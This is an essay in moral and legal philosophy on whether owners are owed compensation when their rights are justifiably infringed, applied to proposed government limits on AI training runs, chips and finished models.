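# Compensation owed when rights are justifiably infringed to avert catastrophe

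## Infringed rights and the AI restrictions in question

It is sometimes right to use, damage or restrict another person's property to prevent a disaster. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether the owner is then owed compensation, and on what ground. The question now arises for AI because several groups want governments to limit the training of AI models, or the use of the chips that run them, to protect public safety.

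The standard example comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, a 1977 lecture published in 1978. A sudden blizzard in the mountains endangers a backpacker's life. The backpacker finds a locked, empty cabin, smashes a window and shelters inside for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the owner's furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks the break-in is permissible. Feinberg added that almost everyone would also think the backpacker owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture.

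### What the cabin owner can claim

The owner's right to the cabin is a *claim-right*, a right that imposes duties on other people. Feinberg contrasts it with a bare liberty, which is only the absence of a duty to refrain. For example, anyone is at liberty to sit on an empty park bench, but has no complaint if a stranger takes it first. The cabin owner does have a complaint against intruders, because everyone has a duty to keep out, even strangers who have promised nothing.

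Feinberg took his next distinction from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that a justified act can still leave a debt. To *infringe* a right is to act against it, and to *violate* a right is to infringe it while "acting wrongly, unjustly, in doing so". On this account, the backpacker infringed the owner's property right without violating it. The backpacker still had a duty to keep out during the storm, but was right not to perform it. That sounds paradoxical, and some philosophers hold instead that the owner's right never covered emergencies.

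Justification also differs from excuse, because the backpacker did the right thing, while a person with an excuse did the wrong thing in circumstances that remove the blame. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, the philosopher Jesse Spafford (2025) describes a case in which a computer glitch sends someone an email that appears to come from an acquaintance and grants permission for some act. The recipient goes ahead, and the acquaintance suffers a heavy loss. The acquaintance never gave permission, so the act infringed a right and was impermissible, but nobody could fault the recipient for trusting the email.

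The two are harder to tell apart for AI than for cabins. Suppose officials stop a training run on excellent evidence of danger and later learn that the model was harmless. If an act's permissibility depends on the actual facts, the officials resemble the recipient of the email. If a serious risk at the time is enough to make an act permissible, they resemble the backpacker, who might have survived outside.

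Compensation makes up for the owner's loss, here the price of a window, some food and some furniture. Punishment is a response to wrongdoing, and the backpacker did no wrong. An apology admits a wrong, which is a little different from the gratitude and regret Feinberg expects from the backpacker. Restitution of gains would require the backpacker to give up whatever the break-in brought, but it saved the backpacker's life, and no sum could match that. Feinberg also distinguishes compensation from charity, comparing it to repaying a debt or returning a borrowed thing. From this he argues that if the owner had no right against the break-in, the backpacker could hardly have a duty to compensate, and any payment would be a kindness.

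### Rights theory, tort law and the Takings Clause

Rights theorists disagree about Feinberg's inference from the fact that the backpacker owes compensation to the conclusion that the backpacker infringed the owner's right. Those who accept it usually hold what Spafford calls the *compensation thesis*, that anyone who infringes a right and causes its holder a loss acquires a special duty to compensate for at least some of that loss. Their main rivals, whom Spafford calls specificationists, think a full statement of the owner's right would contain an exception for people in mortal danger, so the backpacker infringed nothing. Spafford rejects the compensation thesis, so a philosopher can agree that the backpacker acted rightly and still doubt that the backpacker alone must pay for the damage.

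The same problem arises in tort law, the branch of law under which people sue one another for harm. Under the doctrine of *private necessity*, a person in an emergency may use or damage another's property to save themselves or a few others, but usually must pay for the damage. Under *public necessity*, a person who damages or destroys property to save the public traditionally owes nothing. A hiker who breaks a window to save himself would have to pay for it, while a mayor who pulls down a house to keep a fire from spreading through a town would owe the householder nothing. This difference is odd if compensation is owed because of the owner's loss.

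The Takings Clause, which ends the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, limits what the government may do: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation". Just compensation normally means fair market value. A government that builds a road across a farm plainly has to pay for the land. The hard cases concern rules that leave the owner in possession but forbid a profitable use, because governments also hold the *police power*, the authority to regulate for health, safety and welfare, and most regulation imposes losses on someone. Courts have several tests for deciding when a rule is severe enough to be a taking.

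The cabin case is simpler than any AI case in ways that matter to all of these approaches. The cabin's owner did not cause the blizzard, whereas an AI firm's own model may be the source of the danger. The backpacker who would pay was also the person saved, but a government that stops a training run acts for everybody, including people in other countries. The owner also lost things with a market price, while an AI firm would mostly lose a head start and the profits it hoped to make from it.

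Few of the restrictions that might prompt a claim for compensation are law. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A firm that restrains itself has no one to claim compensation from. Claims would arise if governments made restraint compulsory, and there are already detailed proposals for doing that.

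### Limits on training

A training run is the computation, on thousands of specialized chips, that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has proposed the most severe limit on FLOP. Its staff expect a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. Member states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site,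 and the treaty's technical body could order a pause partway through.

These limits are below the amount of computation firms already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Unless it won an exemption, a leading firm would therefore lose all its future large models for a period that Scher and colleagues think might last decades. They acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but accept them as smaller than the risk of extinction.

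The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts of AI progress, has proposed milder limits that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) begins with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a government could enforce by making firms spend all their computing power on serving customers. Instead of a pause, the government could require firms to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers, perhaps 70 percent, and to safety research, perhaps 25 percent, and to publish the code and results of that research. Another option is to bar firms from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly. Outside assessors would judge the risk each firm poses, and the government might require the firm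 to keep the chance of existential catastrophe below 1 percent per month.

By November the project had a more definite plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that auditors verify how each firm divides its computing power and that, from January 2027, no more than 15 percent go to capabilities research, the work that makes models more able. In their example, a firm uses 64 percent of its computing power for this research and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a slightly looser cap of about 20 percent, the research share falls to 19 percent and the customers' share rises to 51. The firm keeps all its chips and might earn more from them for a while, if enough customers want the extra service, but it gives up much of the research on which its next model depends. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap would delay the runaway phase of AI improving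 AI by a year, though they say they are not very confident in any single detail.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the AI firms concerned, has also asked for a law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the firms, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a firm that had trained a much stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competition and investors.

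The wait covers only the use of a model in research, so the firm could keep selling the model to customers in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that 60 days of waiting would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and 14 days by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. A rule that slows the field so little also places only a small burden on any one firm, at least if its rivals are under the same rule.

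A firm that slows down alone bears a larger burden than one that slows down with its rivals. Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times reported that the company's shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors were not obviously alarmed, though one morning's trading is poor evidence. If Amodei is right about the race, a delay harms a firm mostly by putting it behind its rivals, and delaying every firm at once would do much less damage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI, a close rival,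 has echoed the call for guardrails.

### Limits on chips

Governments could also regulate hardware, and the lightest measure is registration. Larsen and Dean would have firms log every job that runs on their chips, with the chip type and the hours, and publish audited totals. The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among three bills that Amodei wants passed. Measures like these cost a firm some money and reduce its privacy somewhat, but the firm can still make full use of its machines.

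Under the MIRI draft, states would have to bring every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at about half capacity, a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why Scher and colleagues would exempt smaller ones. A well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster large enough to be covered, so the rule would reach well beyond AI companies.

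A firm whose chips have moved to a monitored site may still own and use them. It loses much more if the authorities order a shutdown, a step that MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty includes for any facility where inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. The firm still owns the chips, but they earn nothing and lose value as newer ones appear. After a confirmed breach, the treaty's governing council could also require the offending side to give up hardware. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the world's existing AI chips, which would make cheating far slower, but chose the more permissive course partly to preserve the safe uses of existing models.

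Export controls are the only limit on chips in this field that is already law on a large scale. Since October 2022, the US government has required licenses for sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. The cost falls on the chipmaker, which keeps its stock but loses a market.

### Limits on finished models

A training run produces a set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up the model. They fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the firm's help.

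A government could stop a firm from releasing its AI models or selling access to them. Anthropic has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. In the European Union, such restrictions can be compulsory. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and may fine a provider that refuses. A withheld model keeps its technical value for a while, but it brings in no revenue and competitors catch up with it.

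Disclosure would also put a firm's trade secrets at risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them keep the models themselves private. MIRI's draft treaty would require much more. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the treaty's technical body would receive the training code, supervised access to all the training data and an estimate of the run's size, and it could later ask for copies of the model, including the final one. The draft would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices off-site, but Scher and colleagues still list the leaking of sensitive information among the plan's risks. Such a leak would be permanent, because no court order could remove a competitor's knowledge of a training method.

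Deletion would destroy everything the run produced, though the firm could train the model again if it kept the code and data and the law allowed it. In the nearest American precedent, the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models that it had built from users' photos after deceiving those users about the feature. Nobody suggested paying Everalbum for the models. A firm that had followed every rule, and whose model officials erased only because it was too dangerous to exist, would have a much better case for compensation.

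## The case that a justified infringement leaves a debt

The main argument that someone like the backpacker owes a debt comes from Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). Thomson imagined a child who will die without a particular drug. The only supply available in time is in a locked box on the back porch of its owner, who is out of town. Thomson thought that bystanders may break open the box and give the child the drug, and that they must afterward offer to pay the owner "some, if not all" of the cost, though the owner may decline.

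From this case she drew a conclusion about rights in general:

1. The rescuers acted permissibly when they broke the box and took the drug.
2. They nevertheless owe the owner payment toward the cost.
3. The best explanation of this debt is that they infringed the owner's rights over the box and the drug.
4. So people can sometimes infringe a right permissibly, and not all rights are absolute.

Someone might reject step 1 and call the break-in wrong but excusable. Thomson replied that an excuse needs a source, such as rage or panic, and that the rescuers need not have one. The child is not theirs, and they can weigh everything calmly before breaking in. A third party who told them that they ought not to go ahead would be mistaken.

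In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) did not try to prove step 2. She treated moral judgments of this kind as data for a theory, and conceded that a reader who thinks them false has a serious objection to everything she builds on them. In a review of the book, Mooney (1992) complained that this method amounts to counting votes, and doubted that the votes would come out the same in every culture. The complaint is weak in the drug case, where almost everyone would expect the rescuers to offer something, but it is more serious where opinion is divided, as it surely is about AI firms.

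The argument depends mostly on step 3, the inference that without a right there would be nothing to pay for. Feinberg made the same inference about the cabin. Specificationists such as Shafer-Landau reject it, but they then need another explanation of the payment.

Thomson's 1990 book added evidence from what people owe each other before they act. Suppose a manufacturer has promised 100 widgets to each of two companies but can make only 100 because a supplier fails. One company would lose $1,000 without its widgets and the other would lose $800. The manufacturer may supply the company with more to lose, but ought first to call the other and try to buy a release from the promise. The second company would have no release to sell if its claim had vanished once it became right to supply the first. Thomson thought the same about property. A father rushing a sick child to the hospital may cut across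 a stranger's land, even if he ruins plantings the stranger depends on for a living, but he should ask permission if there is time.

The philosopher Danny Frederick argues in *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* that the debt is simpler to explain if the backpacker infringed the owner's right. An ordinary burglar has to pay because the burglar infringed the owner's right, so one explanation would cover both of them. A theory of built-in exceptions has to invent a new right to payment for each kind of emergency. This simplicity is an advantage, but only for someone who already accepts that the backpacker owes payment.

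### How much the rescuers must pay

Thomson wrote "some, if not all" because the rescue is everyone's business, including the owner's. The rescuers may not make the owner bear the whole cost, but the owner has no claim to be spared it entirely. Suppose the box and the drug cost $300 and there were two rescuers. If the three divide the cost equally, each bears $100, so the rescuers pay the owner $200 in total. Thomson preferred not to call this payment compensation, since its point is to reduce the owner's loss to the level of everyone else's.

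This explanation of the amount casts doubt on step 3. If the rescuers must pay because people should share the burden of saving a child, they might have to pay even if they had infringed no right. Thomson could answer that strangers have no general duty to even out one another's losses, and that the rescuers are responsible for this loss because they caused it by taking what was not theirs. That seems right, but it means that the owner's right explains why the rescuers owe something, while fairness determines how much.

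In 1990 she attached more importance to who benefits. If the sick child is the father's own, she thought, he should not make the landowner pay any of the cost, other things being equal. If the child is a third party's, the landowner should perhaps contribute too. She also listed limits on the debt that follows a broken promise. Nobody owes anything if the breach caused no loss, and a professor who misses an appointment does not owe a student for a house the student bet on the professor keeping it. Sometimes the victim's ability to absorb the loss far more easily, or the promise-breaker's lack of fault, is a reason to leave the loss with the victim.

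Thomson accepts the compensation thesis only with exceptions. Spafford lists Feinberg and Lomasky among those who accept it in full, and says that Thomson and Frederick exempt some blameless infringers without giving a principled reason.

### From the debt to the right, and back again

Thomson inferred the right from the debt in the drug case, but she also reasoned from the right to the debt. On her account, the father must pay for at least some of the damage he caused because he infringed the landowner's claim that others stay off the land.

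This reasoning need not be circular, although it looks that way. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection, because reading a thermometer requires no assumptions about infections. Similarly, people judge that the rescuers owe the owner something before they have any theory of rights. They also have other reasons to think that the owner has rights over the box, since the owner bought it and may ordinarily keep others out of it. The reasoning would be circular only if the right were the sole ground for believing in the debt and the debt were the sole ground for believing in the right.

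Thomson's argument from the debt to the right needs only the premise that nothing else explains the debt so well, whereas arguing from the right to the debt needs something close to the compensation thesis. Spafford thinks the argument from the debt also presupposes that thesis, but this seems too strong. Smoking can be the best explanation of one patient's cancer even though many smokers never get cancer, and an infringed right can likewise explain the rescuers' debt even if some other infringements leave none. The drug case alone therefore cannot establish the general thesis. Applying the argument to an AI firm would require that thesis, because the firm's case is not one in which nearly everyone already sees a debt.

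### Stringency and very large harms

If people may infringe a right to save a child, the right's strength, which Thomson called its stringency, is limited. An absolute right would be infinitely stringent, and she thought property rights plainly are not. In 1977 she suggested that a right is more stringent the more its holder values the thing in question. Someone may snap your ordinary toothpick to save a life, for example, even if you refuse. But if the owner of the drug that would save the child valued it and its box immensely, and for no disreputable reason, Thomson thought the rescuers would have to hold back, though she felt some sympathy for the opposite view.

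By 1990 she was measuring a claim's stringency by how bad its infringement would be for the holder, whatever the holder thinks. A kick in the shin infringes a weak claim if it only leaves a bruise, but a very stringent one if the victim has a disease that makes kicks fatal. This explains why a right not to be killed is much stronger than a right to a chair, and why infringing a more stringent claim must do more good to be justified.

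Thomson denied that preventing a large enough harm can override every right. Under her High-Threshold Thesis, benefits to different people do not add up, and an infringement is permissible only if at least one person would gain enough to justify it alone. Since it is wrong to kill one person to save another, under the thesis it is also wrong to kill one person to save a billion. She admitted that many people grow nervous as the numbers rise, and she rested no later argument on the thesis. Mooney found it implausible for weak claims, because it seems acceptable to tweak one person's nose to prevent a million other nose-tweakings.

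The thesis seldom protects property from measures against a catastrophe, because saving a single life is enough to override most property rights. It causes more difficulty when the catastrophe is unlikely. Thomson measured a chance of a benefit by the size of the benefit times the increase in its probability, but she still required that one person's chance be enough to justify the infringement. If restricting a lab lowered everyone's risk of death by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average among eight billion people. But each person would gain only a one-in-a-million chance, which may be too little to justify a heavy loss to the lab's owners. A reduction of one in a hundred could be enough. Anyone who thinks that saving 8,000 lives would obviously justify the restriction has a reason to reject the thesis.

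The size of the harm averted affects only whether the infringement is permissible. On Thomson's view, a more urgent need overrides the owner's right without abolishing it, so the owner of a drug taken to save lives has the same claim to compensation whether the rescuers saved one child or a whole city.

### Lomasky's version for strong property rights

Thomson's view is uncomfortable for people who believe in very strong property rights, because it lets others weigh those rights against competing goods. Loren Lomasky (1991), in the yearbook *Compensatory Justice*, edited by John Chapman, tries to keep both the strong rights and the backpacker's debt. Lomasky describes people as "project pursuers" who have aims that matter specially to them and who need others not to interfere. Everyone therefore has reason to accept strict mutual restraint, but only as long as it leaves them able to live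 a life of their own. A person about to freeze has no such reason. For Lomasky, the property right is as strong as ever within its limits, but it does not extend to the backpacker caught in the blizzard.

The owner's consent is not needed either. Lomasky cites Thomson's *Rights and Compensation* (1980), in which the owner could press a switch to coat all the furniture in fireproof foam so that nobody could burn it. She thought pressing it would be wrong. Frederick similarly concludes that if the owner is at home and refuses to open the door, the hiker may force her way in but must pay for what she uses, and the owner owes her an apology.

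Once the storm has passed, both parties again have reason to respect each other's holdings. The break-in upset the moral balance between them, and payment restores it. It is less obvious why the backpacker, who did nothing wrong, should be the one to pay. The philosopher Philip Montague had argued in 1984 that it is implausible to treat an innocent person like a vandal. Lomasky answers that the loss has already occurred and one of two innocent people must bear it. The break-in saved the backpacker's life, so the backpacker has the best reason to regard the damage as a bargain. Lomasky thinks that when people could either provide something for themselves or get it from others, the burden falls first on them.

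Lomasky changes the story to show that payment does not make every intrusion permissible. One backpacker, who enjoys danger, goes into the mountains only when a storm is coming and has now broken into his forty-third cabin. He always pays generously, but he still wrongs the owner because he could easily have stayed at home. Another backpacker passes a commercial shelter with a high but ordinary price and breaks into the cabin next door because repairs will cost less. He also acts wrongly, even if he pays the owner triple damages. But if the shelter demanded 80 percent of everything he owned and would ever earn, Lomasky thinks he could probably break into the cabin.

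The weak point of this account is its idea that rights have a border. If the owner's right does not apply during the blizzard, it is hard to see what the backpacker infringed, and the theory begins to resemble the view that the right contained an exception. Lomasky answers that an emergency suspends rights only temporarily, and that a person who takes another's property must intend to put things right afterward. This supports payment when the emergency ends and ordinary dealings resume, but it helps less when the danger, and the restriction that guards against it, might last for decades.

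### Full loss or foreseeable loss

In *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, Peter Vallentyne asks whether intruders owe their victims compensation for all the harm they cause or only for the harm they are responsible for. He proposes, without claiming a full defense, that people who knowingly violate someone's rights owe compensation for all of the resulting harm. On his view, people whose intrusion was not wrong, or who could not reasonably have known that it was, owe compensation only for the harm they are responsible for, which excludes harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

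Suppose the box on the porch also contained the only copy of the owner's unpublished novel, and breaking the box destroyed it. A thief would owe compensation for the novel as well as the drug and the box, but the rescuers would owe it only for the drug and the box, unless they had reason to suspect that something else was inside. Similarly, a government that justifiably halts a training run could foresee that chips would sit idle, but perhaps not that the delay would ruin a merger the lab was negotiating in secret.

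Vallentyne considers only victims who never pose any risk of harm to others. The owner of the drug is such a victim. A lab that a government stops because its model might be dangerous probably poses some risk, so someone who accepts Vallentyne's answer would need a further argument to apply it to the lab.

### A lab barred from a training run

Suppose a government justifiably bars a lab from a training run. The lab has the same kind of claim as the drug's owner only if it had a right to run the computation, the government infringed that right, and the lab suffered a measurable loss.

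The loss is hard to estimate. Idle chips have a rental price, and a run stopped halfway has wasted a known amount of computation, but the profits of a model that nobody trained are much more speculative. They depend on whether rivals are under the same ban, and on whether the run would have ended in the disaster the government feared, in which case the lab would have made no profits. Still, uncertainty about the amount does not cancel a debt, and courts often have to estimate lost profits. Thomson's rule of equal shares would even favor the lab, since its share of a $1 billion loss split among about 340 million Americans would be about $3.

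If the lab has the right and has not agreed to the ban, the ban infringes that right. Unlike the backpacker, a government usually has time to ask. Thomson's duty to seek a release and Lomasky's story of the commercial shelter both suggest that the government should first try to buy the lab's agreement at a reasonable price, and compel the lab only if it refuses or demands a ruinous sum.

The right is the hardest of the three to establish. A lab that owns its chips clearly has a claim against anyone who breaks in and uses them, but an order not to perform a certain computation lets the lab keep its chips and use them for other work. The lab has to show that owning the chips includes a claim to use them for the banned computation, and Thomson held that what ownership includes varies with the law in force. If a legislature bans large training runs before the lab begins one, the ban may change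 what chip owners are entitled to do, in which case it infringes no right. A lab that had already begun a lawful run would be in a stronger position.

The lab also cannot infer the right from the debt, as Thomson did for the drug, because people who agree that the rescuers should pay for the box do not agree that anyone should pay the lab. It has to establish the right independently.

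## The case that no right is infringed or no debt follows

Specificationists think that a justified act never infringes a right, so a lab under a justified training ban would have no infringed right to be compensated for. Others accept that people can justifiably infringe rights, but deny that the infringer then owes a special debt. To claim compensation for an infringed right, the lab would have to answer both objections.

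### Rights with their exceptions built in

The claim that justified acts infringe nothing begins with a puzzle about Feinberg's cabin. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, sets out four statements that each look true but contradict one another:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission.
3. So nobody else may use it without permission.
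4. But the freezing backpacker may use it without permission.

Rejecting the fourth statement would mean that the backpacker should freeze outside. Feinberg and Thomson have to reject the step to the second statement or the step to the third, and Shafer-Landau complains that they never say which. He argues that a real right imposes a real duty, and that having a duty not to do something means that one may not do it. He therefore gives up the first statement. In his view, the owner's right is absolute, in that nothing outweighs it, but narrower than owners tend to suppose because it contains an exception for emergencies like this one.

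A defender of Thomson can answer that "duty" has two senses. Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, distinguishes a duty owed to another person, which something weightier can override, from an overall moral requirement, which nothing can override. The third statement follows from an overall requirement, but the owner's right may create only a duty owed to the owner.

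Oberdiek (2010) explains in *Specifying Constitutional Rights* that, for Shafer-Landau, rights are the conclusions of moral arguments rather than their premises. On this view, the right not to be killed is really a right not to be killed unjustly, so one has to decide whether a killing was unjust before one can tell whether it infringed the right. Thomson relied on this idea in her 1971 article on abortion and later renounced it. Oberdiek's *Lost in Moral Space* (2004) attacked the distinction she came to rely on, between infringing a right and violating it. If a right already allows for every justified act, every infringement is also a violation, and the distinction is redundant.

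For a lab, this means the danger of a particular training run helps determine whether owning chips includes a right to carry it out. If the danger justifies the ban, the lab never had that right.

### The missing list of exceptions

Feinberg objected that nobody has ever fully specified even one right, and that people could not know which rights they had if each one contained unknown exceptions. Shafer-Landau grants that full specification may be impossible, because unforeseen cases can force a revision. But a right can exist even if nobody knows its full content, and people can still know most of it. A cabin owner can be sure that the right holds against burglars but not against the freezing backpacker, yet be unsure about a hiker with a sprained ankle.

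This reply defends the existence of specified rights better than their usefulness. Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, doubts that a right can guide people who must weigh every other consideration before learning whether it exists. Suppose a firm is deciding in January whether to spend $1 billion on chips, and wonders what rights it would have if a government halted its training in June. Thomson could tell the firm that a justified halt would not extinguish whatever rights it had in January, while a specificationist could say only that the firm's rights depend on evidence nobody has yet.

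Oberdiek considers a similar worry about constitutional rights, which people with very different moral outlooks have to share. Stating rights broadly helps, because people can then accept the same right for different reasons. But Oberdiek argues that this agreement breaks down once a hard case forces people to say what the right is for. A training ban would surely force them to do so.

Thomson raised a different objection, that one must work out when it is permissible to enter the cabin before writing the exceptions, so the right cannot explain why entering is permissible. Shafer-Landau answers that the exceptions may be few and general, so people can state them before a new case arises. He adds that anyone who weighs an infringed right against a life must also work out when infringing it is permissible. He seems correct about that, and it means that specificationism by itself does not settle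 how far property rights extend. A specificationist could hold that the owner of a data center may train anything short of a weapon.

It then matters who writes the exceptions. The legal scholar Grégoire Webber, whom Oberdiek discusses, would leave the limits of constitutional rights to the legislature and let courts correct only clear mistakes. Under his approach, the Constitution would rarely protect a lab against a statute banning large training runs. Oberdiek accepts that constitutional rights have built-in limits, but denies that this gives legislatures the last word. If courts may decide that a ban went beyond any justified limit, a lab can still argue that the danger was too slight to justify it.

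### What remains of a defeated claim

*In Defence of Infringement* (Botterell 2008) argues that Oberdiek's criticisms of Thomson fail and that justified infringements remain a real category. Oberdiek replied the same year without conceding. Kiesewetter has since defended Botterell's side in more detail with the example of a promise. Alan promises to help Belma move house, but on the day his child falls ill and he rightly stays at home. He still has reason to tell Belma he is sorry, to offer help on another day, and perhaps to contribute to any costs she incurred by relying on him. If he had reached her by phone, she could have released him from the promise. Kiesewetter argues that these are typical marks of a right, and that the best explanation of them is that Belma had one all along.

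Another version of the story tests whether an outweighed promise keeps any force. Suppose an old friend is in town for one day, and Alan has slightly more reason to see this friend than to keep his promise. He then learns that a second friend, equally dear to him, will be helping Belma. Keeping the promise and seeing the second friend together now outweigh seeing the first friend. They could not if the first friend's visit had cancelled the promise, because Alan would then have equal reason to see each friend.

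This argument is strong against anyone who thinks nothing remains of a defeated claim, but weaker against Shafer-Landau, who allows that considerations too weak to amount to a right can still explain why the backpacker should feel regret. Kiesewetter suspects that a specificationist who admits surviving "claims" and reserves the word "right" for undefeated ones disagrees with Thomson mostly about words. A lab could accept that usage, since it needs only a claim of its own that survives the justification and calls for repair. But Kiesewetter's argument does not depend on compensation. He invites readers who doubt that Alan owes any to rely on the other marks of a surviving claim, so his case supports surviving claims more firmly than it supports debts.

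### Payment without an infringed right

Shafer-Landau thinks the backpacker very likely owes the owner something, but denies that this proves an infringement. A driver who fills a car at a gas station owes the price of the gas, yet hasn't infringed anyone's right. The station owner's right is that nobody take the gas without paying. Similarly, a cabin owner might have a right that nobody shelter there in an emergency and then refuse to pay. The backpacker would infringe that right by later refusing to pay, but not by breaking the window in the storm.

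But the driver accepted an offer, and the cabin owner made none. The example therefore shows that people can owe money without infringing a right, but not why the backpacker owes it. Also, if payment is strictly a condition of entry, a backpacker with no money has no permission to enter and ought to freeze, which is implausible. The condition has to be milder, such as paying when one can.

The condition most likely rests on fairness. Keating's *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie* (2005) discusses a ship whose crew kept it tied to another company's dock during a storm, which damaged the dock. Keating holds that the emergency extinguished the dock owner's right to exclude the ship. The wrong would be to save the ship at the dock owner's expense without paying for the damage, because whoever benefits from an act should bear its costs. Shafer-Landau also mentions a utilitarian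 ground, that the results would be very bad if people could take what they needed without asking or paying.

The US Supreme Court has described the Takings Clause in much the same way, saying in a passage Schauer quotes that the clause does not prohibit the taking of property but "places a condition on the exercise of that power". On this reading, if the government takes land for a highway and pays for it, the owner has lost nothing that the Constitution promised.

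A specificationist can therefore support paying a restricted lab. But the argument would have to start from fairness, because Oberdiek has concluded that if the owner's right has a gap in emergencies, no duty to pay can rest on that right. Under Keating's principle, those who benefit from the restriction would pay, and when a catastrophe is averted that is nearly everyone.

### Blameless infringers

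People who accept that the backpacker infringed a right can still deny that the infringement created a debt. Shafer-Landau gives the example of someone who runs across a neighbor's lawn to save a drowning child. On Thomson's view the rescuer infringes the neighbor's right, but surely the rescuer owes nothing. The example is weakened by the fact that the neighbor has lost nothing. If the rescuer had flattened a greenhouse on the way, many people would think that somebody should help pay for it.

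Spafford has a more serious argument, which concerns reasonable mistakes. In one of his cases, an innocent person has an identical twin who is a mass murderer, now on a killing spree. The innocent twin's car breaks down, and she walks up to a stranger to ask for help. The stranger has seen the murderer's face on the news and knocks her unconscious, which costs her a great deal. Spafford finds three plausible claims about the case that cannot all be true:

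- The stranger infringed the twin's right.
- Whoever infringes a right must, alone, compensate the victim.
- An acceptable theory of rights cannot unfairly make a blameless person bear the whole cost of such a mistake.

It seems hard to deny that the twin's right was infringed, because she did nothing to lose it. A specificationist could add an exception for reasonable mistakes, but then the stranger would have acted permissibly, which Spafford denies. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen would give up the third claim because, although it may be unfair to charge the stranger, it would be more unfair to charge the twin, especially if other people keep making the same mistake about her and she bears the loss each time. Spafford replies that the two could split the cost, and concludes that the compensation thesis is the claim to reject.

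The thesis is easier to defend than Spafford allows, because it requires compensation for only some of the loss. The stranger could owe half, which would satisfy the thesis and is exactly what Spafford's own solution requires when only two people are involved. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone else should share the loss.

### Sharing bad luck

Spafford uses *luck egalitarianism* to decide who should share the burden. This is the theory that inequalities are just only if they reflect certain choices by the people who are worse off. Suppose a coyote bites a baby on a front step and leaves her in lifelong pain. Luck egalitarians think that others should bear part of her misfortune, but not that of an adult who wrestles a coyote for fun. In another of Spafford's examples, a coyote that has escaped from a zoo bites a runner in a safe city. The runner's choice led to the injury, but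 nobody could have foreseen it, so Spafford treats the runner like the baby.

The stranger who struck the twin could not have foreseen harming an innocent person either. If everyone was equally well off beforehand, everyone should share the loss equally. If the stranger and the twin were the only people alive, a loss of $12,000 would cost them $6,000 each. In a population of 12,000, it would cost each person a dollar. The stranger would still owe the twin an apology.

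This reasoning probably does not cover the backpacker. The backpacker knows that breaking the window will cost the owner money, just as a government that orders a lab to stop training knows that the order will cost the lab money. Spafford's rule is that people can lose a special share only if their evidence suggested that their act would impose a cost, and the backpacker meets that condition. But he defends the rule by appealing to blame, and the backpacker deserves none. The theory does not settle the central case without a clearer account of people who knowingly and rightly cause losses. The intuition behind the trilemma is also much weaker in this case, since few people would think it unfair to charge someone for damage they chose to do.

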